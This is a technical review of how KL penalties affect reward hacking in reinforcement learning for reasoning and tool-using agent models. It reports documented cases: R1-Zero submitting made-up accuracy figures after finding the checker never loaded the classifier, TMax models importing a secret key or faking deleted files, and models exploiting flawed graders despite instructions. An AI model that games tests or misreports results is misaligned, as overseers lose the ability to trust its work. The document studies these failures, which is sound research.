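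A penalty of R1-Zero's size does little to prevent this. Suppose the reference would switch languages at a given point once in 1,000 times, and the policy learns to do it every time. Each switch then adds about 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. Ten switches add 69 nats, which at β = 0.001 is a penalty of 0.07, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected gain in reward would exceed this penalty if switching raised the chance of a correct answer by more than seven percentage points. After the next reset of the reference, the same switching would carry almost no penalty.

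In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined checkpoints from the training of a small open model and found that language mixing increased steadily with reinforcement learning. Among responses to the same question, those that mixed languages scored better, so GRPO made them more common. Models fresh from pretraining already mixed languages occasionally, and training reinforced this, as it can reinforce an exploit that is within a model's reach from the start.

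Their measurements of R1-Zero itself are puzzling. On Chinese versions of 500 MATH problems, it switched languages in 10.9% of its answers, compared with 27.1% for R1, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to stay in one language. Neither model switched on the English versions. Li and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from DeepSeek's account because they generated text by always taking the most probable next token. DeepSeek sampled at random during training, which also brings out less likely behavior.

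DeepSeek's remedy in R1 was to fine-tune the base model on thousands of readable examples, made by having people and a language model rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning, and then to add a language-consistency reward to reinforcement learning. This reward was the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency steadily declined without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. Li and colleagues found a larger drop when they blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered Chinese prompts: its accuracy on the MATH problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. However, this model had learned to reason in mixed languages and had no chance to adapt to the restriction. The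 same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

DeepSeek thus needed a separate reward to control style, even though its objective already contained a KL penalty. But mixing languages isn't an exploit, since the model still has to solve the problem to earn the accuracy reward. Large changes in style and reward hacking can each occur without the other.

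### Did R1-Zero learn exploits?

DeepSeek reports reward hacking only with the learned helpfulness model, not with the answer checkers. This is weak evidence that the checkers weren't exploited, since a successful exploit would look like a correct answer in the training statistics. Some of the rewards were also easy to get without sound reasoning. R1's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight answer options, so a random guess would get the accuracy reward up to a quarter of the time.

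Some evidence comes from an outside test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models multi-step tasks with access to a command line and files. The models could take shortcuts, but honest solutions also existed. R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of cases, the highest rate of any model, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted plausible but made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

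Both models came from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the gap must come from what DeepSeek did after pretraining. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or DeepSeek-V3's supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences may have suppressed a tendency that the base model already had. Thaman didn't test the base model, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty either, but it does show that a model trained with a weak penalty and regular resets can have a high rate of exploits, at least on tasks quite unlike its training questions.

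### NVIDIA's prolonged training

In 2025, DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Dr. GRPO removed the penalty. NVIDIA kept it in ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which tested how much a small model could improve with much longer training than usual. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) describe a recipe for this kind of training in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating R1, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following. They set β to 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's value.

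The training consisted of eight successive runs. When scores on validation problems dropped or stopped improving, the researchers sometimes made a "hard reset", replacing the reference with a recent version of the policy and clearing the optimizer's stored state. When they extended the first run without a reset, its Codeforces score fell sharply. After a reset, validation scores improved again. Since the reset changed both the reference and the optimizer state, the recovery can't be credited to the new reference alone.

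*Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping a KL penalty because it stabilizes training, keeps the model's responses varied and limits overfitting to "spurious reward signals". The researchers accept that a penalty may be unhelpful for a base model, which has to change a lot to learn to reason. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so they thought it was worth keeping the trained model close to it.

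ProRL resets the reference policy because the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the useful updates. This is surprising when β is only 0.0001, but the k3 estimator may be part of the reason. It includes the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, which can be very large for a single token. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.00001, sampling that token once adds about 50,000 to the estimate. Multiplied by β, that is still about 5, before any averaging over tokens.

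The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. A smaller experiment compared training without a KL penalty (β = 0) and with a weak one (β = 0.0001). Without the penalty or another countermeasure, the variety of the model's responses collapsed early. The penalty reduced the problem, but so did DAPO's looser upper clipping limit and an adaptive bonus for randomness. The researchers didn't compare how often the models exploited their rewards, so their argument about spurious rewards remains untested.

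Their coding reward was the fraction of tests passed, and a small β gives little protection against exploits of that reward. In the earlier example with 20 tests, the optimal policy at β = 0.0001 would multiply the exploit's odds relative to the honest program by e^500.

The penalty didn't prevent every unwanted behavior either. During the third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model kept repeating its answer instead of stopping. The researchers fixed this by penalizing responses that didn't end properly, much as DeepSeek had changed its reward to address language mixing.

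Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued training a later ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, despite periodic resets. (*Scaling Up RL* refers to "hundreds of thousands of steps", so the two papers probably count steps differently.) Another 535 steps of the same training raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. When they instead sampled 512 responses per question, up from 16, the score reached 63.0 after 191 steps, and coding and logic scores also rose.

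The larger samples would also turn up rare exploits more often. If a model produces an exploit once in 1,000 responses to a question, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1.6% with 16 samples and 40% with 512.

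## DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Dr. GRPO: the penalty removed

In early 2025, three open projects trained reasoning models without a KL penalty (β = 0). All three worked mainly with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and used programs to check answers to mathematics problems. They gave different reasons for dropping the penalty, and only one tested whether dropping it helped.

### The published reasons

*DAPO* says that the goal in RLHF is to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point. But a model that learns to reason at length "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so the paper considers the KL penalty "not necessary". This is a good reason to expect the penalty to hinder training, but it doesn't show that all of the divergence is useful, since a model can also drift toward an exploit. *DAPO* treats reward hacking separately, as a weakness of learned reward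 models that it avoids by checking answers instead.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a modified version of GRPO, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. In their view, the KL penalty serves the same purpose as in RLHF, which is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. A rule-based verifier doesn't learn from examples, so they conclude that it eliminates "the concerns of distributional shift" and makes the penalty unnecessary. They add that removing the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve performance, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0 throughout and didn't compare it with other values.

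Their argument holds for one kind of error. A program that compares a final answer with the number 42 gives the same verdict however strange the preceding text is. But a consistent verdict can be a poor measure of the task. If the starting model nearly always passes a test suite by writing a working program, a pass is good evidence that the program works. If training then makes programs that return stored answers common, a pass is much weaker evidence, although the test suite hasn't changed. This is also a distributional shift, and a rule-based verifier doesn't prevent it. The risk is smaller in mathematics, where a model that hasn't solved the problem needs a lucky guess or a flawed argument that happens to end in the right number.

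Drift can also worsen performance that the verifier doesn't measure. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which Liu and colleagues cite as their example of rule-based verifiers, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained an assistant with PPO and verifiable rewards at values of β from 0.1 down to 0.001. Lower values let the model drift further from its starting point, and models that drifted further typically had lower average scores across a broad set of tests, though in one comparison the model that drifted furthest had the highest average. More drift didn't necessarily bring more reward on two mathematics datasets. Some 8-billion-parameter models reached 89.4% on grade-school mathematics, above the released model's 87.6%, but tended to do worse on other tests.

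These losses were in general ability, so they aren't evidence of reward hacking. The model had also already learned to be an assistant, so it had more skills to lose than a base model. The values of β aren't directly comparable with those in other recipes, because a correct answer earned a reward of 10. The β of 0.05 used for the final 8-billion-parameter model was equivalent to 0.005 with a reward of 1.

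Training can use a reference policy without a KL penalty. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes calibrating the reward against that policy, which largely preserved response quality at β = 0.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero's comparison

The third project, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave practical reasons for dropping the KL penalty and ran an experiment. It trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO instead of GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with nothing extra for formatting. Hu, Zhang and colleagues say that a KL term uses computing power, adds code and gives developers another setting to tune. The term requires a reference copy of the model to score every response. For their 32-billion-parameter model, that copy takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

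Open-Reasoner-Zero compared three versions of training on its 7-billion-parameter model: one with a KL term in the loss, as in GRPO; one with the term in the reward, as in RLHF; and one with neither. Training without a KL term was the most stable and gave the highest average score on two mathematics tests and one of graduate-level science. The model's responses also grew longer. Both KL terms slowed training.

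Another experiment started from a Llama 3.1 model that had already been trained on worked examples of reasoning. Training was again most stable, and final performance best, without a KL term in the loss. In early runs, a KL term in the reward had also significantly affected the model's reasoning.

This is useful evidence that a KL penalty can slow learning in mathematics, but Hu and colleagues don't state β in their text, so it's hard to say how strong a penalty the result applies to. Values in recipes of the time ranged from R1-Zero's 0.001 to DeepSeekMath's 0.04. Longer responses also aren't clear evidence of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero's code, like several other PPO libraries, divides each response's loss by its length. A long wrong answer is therefore discouraged less per token than a short one, which encourages the model to make its wrong answers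 longer.

Almost nothing in the objective limited drift in the version without KL terms. Training updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping never took effect. The remaining limits were a small learning rate and the length of the run. General knowledge didn't suffer, at least in the 32-billion-parameter model. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, rose from the base model's 83.3 to 84.9, and on the harder MMLU-Pro from 55.1 to 74.4. For a base model trained on reasoning problems, the old worry about losing skills seems much less serious.

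Hu and colleagues also claim that their minimal reward "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". They suspected from preliminary experiments that more complicated rewards might allow it. They examined the trained model's responses for signs of reflection, such as "wait" and "recheck", but don't report searching for exploits.

Their choice of problems supports the claim better than the simplicity of the reward does. They left out multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their program couldn't check reliably. They also used a language model to estimate how often each problem could be solved, and removed those with a pass rate of zero. This excluded many of the tasks where an exploit would be the only way to earn reward.

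The last stage of training partly undid this protection. After 1,100 steps, Hu and colleagues collected about 13,000 problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had answered correctly fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts, and trained on them for another 100 steps. A set chosen this way can include problems the model can't solve and problems whose official answer is wrong, on which the model can earn the reward only by luck or by making an error.

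The run was also large enough to produce rare responses. Each step used 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, so the first 1,100 steps produced about 9 million responses. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per response would be expected to appear about nine times, even if drift never made it more likely.

### DAPO's scores

DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. Its developers added their changes one at a time and reported the score after each, but they didn't list removing the KL penalty as a step or say whether the plain GRPO run had one. If it did, the effect of removing the penalty is mixed with the effect of another change. Otherwise, every score in the series comes from training without the penalty.

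DAPO's developers built it on verl, an open-source training library. verl's *Recipe* gives results for three reproduction runs, which correspond to the last three steps.

| Training | *DAPO* | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | – |
| + looser upper clipping limit (Clip-Higher) | 38 | – |
| + gradual penalty for very long responses | 41 | 44 |
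| + equal weight for every token | 42 | 50 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 52 |

Dynamic sampling and equal token weights added 8 points and 1 point respectively in the original series, but 2 and 6 in the reproduction. When measured effects vary this much between two sets of runs, nobody can work out the effect of a change that was never tested separately.

A later experiment did vary β alone. *AGPO* (2026) used a different algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B at β = 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. On AIME 2024, the model solved 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5% of problems, respectively, on a single attempt. The order was the same on four other tests, with differences of less than two points. At all three settings, the model solved about 77% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in 256 attempts. A penalty of R1-Zero's size therefore seems to reduce single-attempt accuracy only slightly and to have little effect on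 how many problems the model can solve given many attempts. Performance declined noticeably over hundreds of steps of training at β = 0, although the researchers still considered it the best setting.

### How the recipes treat rare responses

Several of DAPO's changes besides removing the KL penalty make it easier for a rare response to become common, whether it is a clever solution or an exploit. So even if DAPO's developers had found more reward hacking than in plain GRPO, they couldn't have attributed it to the missing penalty.

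DAPO introduced Clip-Higher because the model's responses to the same question were becoming nearly identical early in training. The tokens that reached the upper clipping limit usually had a probability below 0.2, so the limit was mainly restricting unlikely tokens. Clip-Higher raised the limit from a 20% increase in probability to 28%, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 before clipping applies, instead of 0.012.

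This small difference compounds from batch to batch. A token that gains the full allowance each time needs 19 batches instead of 25 to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.95, and 47 instead of 64 to go from one in a million to one in ten. The limit matters in practice because DAPO makes 16 updates on each batch of responses. Its developers wanted unusual reasoning steps to spread, but the rule depends only on probabilities and advantages, so a token that begins an exploit gets the same extra room.

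A group gives GRPO no gradient when all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these groups and samples more prompts until it has 512 groups with mixed results. A group with one success and 15 failures stays in, and the success gets the same advantage as in plain GRPO, √15, or about 3.9.

Dynamic sampling increases the number of responses the model produces for each batch. If DAPO has to discard half of the groups, it samples twice as many prompts, so an exploit that occurs in one in a million responses appears about once in 61 batches instead of once in 122. Finding the exploit takes fewer batches but the same number of responses.

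This recipe reinforces an exploit most on problems that the model usually fails. If the other 15 responses in the group fail, the exploit counts as the only success, and training reinforces it strongly. If the other 15 are correct, the checker passes all 16, so DAPO discards the group and does not reinforce the exploit.

Dr. GRPO gives rare successes less weight than GRPO does. Liu and colleagues stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation because the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With rewards of 1 and 0, a lone success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.9, and a success in an evenly split group gets 0.5 instead of 1. The lone success therefore counts about twice as much as the other, down from almost four times as much under GRPO.

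Dr. GRPO also removed GRPO's division by response length, which reinforced each token of a short correct response more strongly than each token of a long one. A response that states a stored answer is usually shorter than one that works the answer out, so GRPO would have favored it. Dr. GRPO thus removed the KL penalty together with two features that could help a rare, short exploit spread. DAPO removed the division by length but kept the division by standard deviation. Two recipes with β = 0 can therefore reinforce the same exploit at quite different rates.

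### Whether anyone looked for exploits

None of the three projects reports measuring how often its models exploited the answer checker. DAPO reports that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems, and interprets this as overfitting. That is the most likely explanation, but exploits that worked only on particular training problems would produce the same pattern, and the paper doesn't describe checking for them. The validation score wouldn't reveal exploits that also worked on new problems, because it also depends on the final answer.

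The projects offer indirect evidence, from a harmless behavior, on whether training produces behaviors that the starting model lacked. DAPO's developers report that their model almost never checked its earlier steps at the start of training but later began to reflect and backtrack. They describe this as the emergence of "entirely new modes of reasoning". Liu and colleagues looked for the same behavior in models before any reinforcement learning and found it in nearly all of them, including smaller Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero. A behavior that seems new may therefore be one that the starting model already produced occasionally.

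The same could be true of an exploit, but it would be harder to establish. Liu and colleagues counted words associated with reflection in 40,000 responses, sampled from 500 questions at 10 levels of randomness. A search of that size would almost certainly find a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses, but would have only about a 4% chance of finding one that occurs once in a million. Open-Reasoner-Zero produced as many responses in five training steps. Failing to find an exploit in a modest sample from the starting model therefore wouldn't show that the model had to drift before it could produce one.

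### Training that collapsed without the penalty

Removing the penalty didn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, April 2025) used GRPO to teach small Qwen2-VL models, which accept images and video, to answer questions about rooms shown in videos, such as how far apart two objects are. With the penalty's coefficient, β, set to 0, training easily collapsed, and the model stopped earning the reward for writing its response in the required format. Setting β to 0.0001 prevented the collapse.

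It's surprising that such a weak penalty made a difference. Liao and colleagues suggest only that it may be related to the kind of task. One possible explanation is that when all 14 responses have the wrong format and the wrong answer, only the KL term produces a gradient. That gradient pulls the policy back toward the starting model, and it can have an effect even when it is small because common optimizers rescale small gradients. The penalty would then stop a collapse early or help the model recover from one, without restraining the model much while it was earning rewards.

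The same project also ran into reward hacking. In one version, Liao and colleagues prompted the model to write what it saw in the video between tags and then give a short answer. Some responses contained an empty pair of thinking tags followed by an answer, which satisfied the format check but skipped the observation. The researchers responded by adding a reward for length. The model then produced extra pairs of tags, which made the response longer without adding meaningful reasoning.

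Their default β was 0.0001, and they don't mention a different value for these runs, so the hacking apparently happened with the penalty on. This fits the earlier calculations, since at this β the penalty for raising an exploit's frequency from one in a million responses to all of them would be only about 0.0014, against a format reward of 1. The penalty was large enough to prevent a collapse but far too small to outweigh the reward from the exploit.

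Liao and colleagues didn't compare how often the model hacked its reward at the two values of β, so the case doesn't show whether the penalty slowed the hacking. Changing the task worked better. The 2-billion-parameter model did best when the prompt asked only for a short answer, with no format reward to exploit. Its average score rose from 23.3 to 35.4.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another collapse. When reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, GRPO without a KL term made more errors as training went on. The models were trained from scratch, so there was no original model to stay close to. The KL term, with β = 0.04, compared the policy with the version that had produced the current batch. It kept repeated updates on the same responses from going too far, much as clipping is meant to. The experiment shows that some limit on updates can be essential, but not that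 the limit has to refer to a starting model.

### From three papers to a default setting

The three papers had a large influence on ordinary practice. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, sets β to zero by default. Its documentation page *GRPO Trainer* justifies this by citing Open-Reasoner-Zero as evidence that the KL term isn't essential, and DAPO and Dr. GRPO as examples of what has become common practice. Of the three, only Open-Reasoner-Zero tested the change, and Dr. GRPO cited it for the possible gain in performance. Much of the published support for the default therefore comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero's experiments, which measured accuracy, stability and response length.

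The verl documentation is more explicit about what developers give up by removing the penalty. For recipes with a KL term in the loss, it recommends starting with a coefficient of about 0.001 and warns that larger values "curb reward hacking but reduce exploration". Its DAPO settings turn off both kinds of KL term.

TRL sets β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, to zero by default. It also makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. The library records the KL divergence from the reference policy only when β is above zero, so a developer who uses the default settings gets no measurement of how far the model has drifted.

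## GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax: recipes for tool-using agents

In 2026, open developers extended training without a KL penalty from mathematics problems to agents, which are models that run commands, search or edit files over many turns before receiving a reward. Lambert's lecture in the RLHF Book describes the penalty as disappearing from these recipes. Newer limits are replacing it, and they compare the policy being trained with the version that generated its samples, not with the starting model.

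### GLM-5

For the reasoning stage of its open model GLM-5, the Chinese company Zhipu AI adapted IcePop, a version of GRPO, and removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). The objective for agent tasks has no KL term either. The report lists a β of 2, but this is a bound on numerical mismatch, not a KL coefficient.

Only part of this training fits the usual argument for dropping the penalty, which is that a program checking answers is hard to fool. Zhipu used "judge models or evaluation systems" to decide whether a response in the reasoning stage passed, so the reward could come from a language model. In mathematics and science, Zhipu also chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. On such problems, an exploit that passes may be the only success among the 32 responses in a group, and GRPO's normalization would then give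 it an advantage of about 5.6.

GLM-5's training ended with on-policy distillation, which pulls the model toward its earlier checkpoints. The model generates responses, and the checkpoints act as teachers. Each token's advantage is log(teacher's probability / model's probability), with no task reward. Suppose the model chooses an exploit 90% of the time and the teacher would choose it once in a million times. The advantage is then about −13.7, which strongly discourages the exploit. If the teacher would also choose it 90% of the time, the advantage is zero and the exploit stays. Zhipu used this stage to recover skills the model had lost between stages, and the teachers included checkpoints from after reinforcement learning, which could have picked up exploits.

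Distillation of this kind has become common. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4 among the models whose developers train specialists in separate domains and then distill them into one model. The distillation stage minimizes a KL divergence from the specialists, so it limits exploits only as well as the specialists' own training did.

### Kimi

Accounts of Kimi, Moonshot AI's series of open models, seem to conflict, mostly because they differ on what counts as a reference policy. Lambert says in his lecture that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. But the abstract of *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* describes Kimi K1.5 and K2 as trained by solving a series of KL-regularized problems.

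For K1.5, Jiaqi's technical notes derive a loss that is the square of

r(x, y) − τ log Z − τ log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives the "Kimi" loss in an equivalent form, also measured against the current policy. If training drives the loss to zero, the new policy is π_t(y|x) · exp(r/τ) / Z, where π_t is the policy at the start of the round, τ is the weight of the KL term and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the usual optimum under a KL penalty, but the next round's loss is measured against the new policy, so Moonshot in effect reset the reference every round.

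As with R1-Zero's resets, the effective penalty weakens with every round. For example, an exploit might start as one in a million responses and be the only kind that earns the reward of 1. If every round reaches its optimum, the exploit would make up about 55% of responses after 14 rounds, even at τ = 1. With a frozen reference, the same penalty would keep it below three in a million.

K2, the trillion-parameter model introduced in *Kimi K2* (2025), belongs to this line. Kimi K2.5, from early 2026, kept a related term. Its objective subtracts τ times the square of each token's log-ratio, again relative to the policy that generated the responses. Apart from a factor of two, this is the k2 estimator of the KL. Kimi K2.5 therefore had a KL-type penalty, but the penalty did not tie it to a frozen starting model.

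There is less evidence on K3. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and Lambert cites Moonshot as having trained it without a KL penalty. Lambert's description also covers K2, so "no KL penalty" may mean only that training didn't compare the policy with a fixed reference. K3 could still have used a term like K2.5's.

### TMax tries a small penalty

The most useful comparison for agents is in *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who included Lambert and were mostly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained small open models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. In each training step, the model made 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests these skills, from 21% to 33%.

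Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered overall reward, and the final recipe omits it (β = 0). Ivison and colleagues report the penalty's effect in one sentence, without giving the coefficient or the scores, so the size of the trade-off is unclear.

Their way of choosing a final model also makes a KL penalty less valuable. They evaluated the model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best score on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark. If a run peaks at step 300 and then collapses, this procedure returns the model from step 300. A developer who needed training to continue for thousands of steps would have more reason to accept a lower reward in exchange for stability.

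The lower reward is hard to interpret too, because many of the tests were poor. After the first version of the work, the researchers used a language model to audit the original 14,601 tasks. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to require a complete solution, and another 10.9% as leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. The early runs, apparently including the KL comparison, used the tasks before they were repaired, so some of the extra reward without a penalty could have come from incomplete work that passed. Incomplete work can't explain all of the gain, at least for the final recipe, because the trained model also improved on separate tests of software engineering and mathematics.

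Lambert's lecture attributes the KL penalty's smaller role to verifiable rewards being "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". The audit suggests that this depends heavily on the tests. Ivison and colleagues had the language model rewrite the faulty tests or remove the leaked answers, and dropped the tasks they couldn't repair. That left 13,565 tasks. They didn't run a second audit to check the repairs.

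They also lightly checked the 9-billion-parameter model's benchmark runs and found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the model had to break a cipher but imported the secret key from the cipher's own code. In its reasoning, the model described this as cheating and noted that it needed fixing, but it submitted the solution anyway. In the other, the model accidentally deleted the financial documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. It reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state.

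Both attempts scored zero on the benchmark, but a weaker test during training might have accepted something similar. Ivison and colleagues leave the connection between their recipe and this behavior to future work. Attributing the behavior to the missing KL penalty would require running the same check on a model trained with the penalty.

Long episodes also give an agent more chances to find an exploit. Over 500 steps, the TMax recipe trains on 128,000 attempts, typically of 25 to 30 turns each. An exploit that the model tries once in a million turns would appear about three times on average, not counting the attempts that the recipe discards. Larger runs give exploits many more chances to appear. Lambert reports that Reflection AI generated over 100 million attempts in training its Beam model.

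### A penalty only at the start

A temporary KL penalty helped a different agent. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries using tools. Without the penalty, the variety of the model's responses collapsed early and accuracy stopped improving. The researchers then set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Variety declined more slowly, and accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run had leveled off.

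The timing may explain why the penalty helped there but lowered reward in TMax. A penalty that lasts only 80 steps can preserve variety while the model is still exploring, without holding back later learning. But the results cover accuracy and variety, not reward hacking, and the penalty would no longer apply if an exploit appeared after step 80.

| Model or recipe | Date | KL penalty | Reason or observed effect |
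|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | KL-type term against the current policy | Part of the update method |
| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | Squared log-ratio against the sampling policy | Part of the update method |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | None | Faster improvement |
| TMax | June 2026 | β = 0 | Higher reward than with a small penalty |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None, according to Lambert | Not known |
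| ReToolSQL | August 2026 | β = 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | Preserves variety early in training |

### Limits based on the sampling policy

Agent training needs some limit on updates because the policy that generates an episode is rarely identical to the one being trained. Developers generate text with separate software built for speed, and small numerical differences between it and the training software change the probabilities. To keep their hardware busy, Zhipu and the TMax researchers also updated the model while generating episodes, so the weights could change before an episode finished.

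These mismatches can ruin a run even when the reward is sound. Zhipu found that non-deterministic versions of one operation in GLM-5's attention mechanism made performance fall drastically after a few steps. A slower, deterministic version solved the problem. In TMax, instability increased after 10 turns and didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five. The collapse that the KL penalty softened may therefore have had little to do with reward hacking.

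TMax handles the mismatch with DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization). The software that generates an episode records the probability it gave each token, and the training software calculates its own probability for the same token. DPPO treats the choice as having two outcomes, this token or any other, and takes the absolute difference between the two programs' probabilities for the token. If the difference exceeds a threshold, 0.1 in TMax, DPPO masks the token, so it contributes nothing to the update.

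Ordinary clipping uses the ratio of the probabilities instead, and so does GLM-5's mask. In its reasoning stage, GLM-5 discards tokens whose ratio falls outside the range from 0.5 to 2. A ratio can be misleading when a token is rare:

| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 3 | 0.0002 |
| Common | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

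GLM-5's rule would discard the rare token, whose probability has changed by only 0.02 percentage points, and keep the common one, whose probability has fallen by 15 points. The rare token's change could easily be numerical noise. DPPO would keep the rare token and mask the common one.

This also means that rare exploits can become common faster. Under a 20% clipping limit, a token needs at least 64 batches to rise from a probability of one in a million to one in ten. DPPO's threshold alone would allow nearly all of that rise in one batch before masking the token, though in practice the small learning rate makes each change far smaller. Like Dr. GRPO, TMax doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a lone success among 32 attempts gets an advantage of 0.97, compared with 5.6 in GLM-5.

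DPPO, GLM-5's masks and Kimi's log-ratio limits stabilize training, but they do not tie the model to its starting behavior. Like ordinary clipping, they compare the model with a recent copy of itself. If both versions already choose an exploit 99% of the time, the difference between them is zero and the mask does nothing.

### Closed laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say whether they use a KL penalty to train their leading models, or publish the β they use. Outside researchers can measure how often a released model exploits its tests, as Thaman did, but they can't match those rates to the strength of the penalty. A low rate might come from a penalty, from better tests or from later training that discouraged cheating. Even a published β would be hard to interpret without the reward scale, the KL estimator and the schedule for resetting the reference model.

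## The UK AI Security Institute's coding experiment

No developer of these recipes reports comparing reward hacking on coding tasks with and without a KL penalty. The closest test comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers originally set out to study something else.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models in coding environments with known flaws. They reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to exploit the flaws also misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. This spread of bad behavior is called emergent misalignment. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training methods, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural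 Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They noticed that a KL penalty seemed to change how the models reasoned about their exploits, and examined this more closely in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026). CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### The setup

Both studies used only very hard competition programming problems. In the June runs, the model could solve less than 2% of them before training. The grader had three flaws copied from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who had found them in Anthropic's real training environments. Each flaw let a program make the tests report success even if it didn't solve the problem, and the same exploits worked on every problem.

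The system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each task, described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. It also told the model that its reasoning must match its output. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests, whether honestly or through an exploit, and 1 point for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

Training used DAPO's objective, with GRPO's KL term added to the loss. In June, the researchers compared β = 0.02 with β = 0, keeping everything else the same. They used three random seeds on a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a single pair of runs on Qwen2.5-32B. At β = 0.02, the KL term made up about 2–3% of the total loss.

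### Hacking with and without the penalty

The models learned to hack in both conditions, so the June runs show that a penalty of this size doesn't prevent hacking. Golechha and colleagues plot the hacking rates over training but don't state how much the final rates or the speed of learning differed between conditions.

In the March study, Golechha and colleagues found similar hacking rates at β = 0 and β = 0.02 in a pair of runs on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. They also trained four models at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to hack at most of these values. In another six runs on the small Olmo model, all at β = 0.02, they varied the instructions about hacking. The model learned to hack every time, soonest when prompted to and latest when prompted not to.

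These results fit the earlier calculations for unsolvable tasks. Passing earns 4 points, so increasing an exploit's frequency from 0.1% to 90% of responses adds about 3.6 points of expected reward, while the KL penalty is about 0.12 at β = 0.02 or 0.6 at β = 0.1. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also tested weak penalties, with a language model supplying the reward, and reports similar reward hacking at every β from 0.001 to 0.1.

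The penalty seemed to slow the hacking. In further runs on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the March study combined β values from 0 to 0.1 with different ways of describing the flaws. The model learned hacking faster and more consistently when β was lower. This is the best evidence in either study that removing the penalty makes an exploit easier to reinforce.

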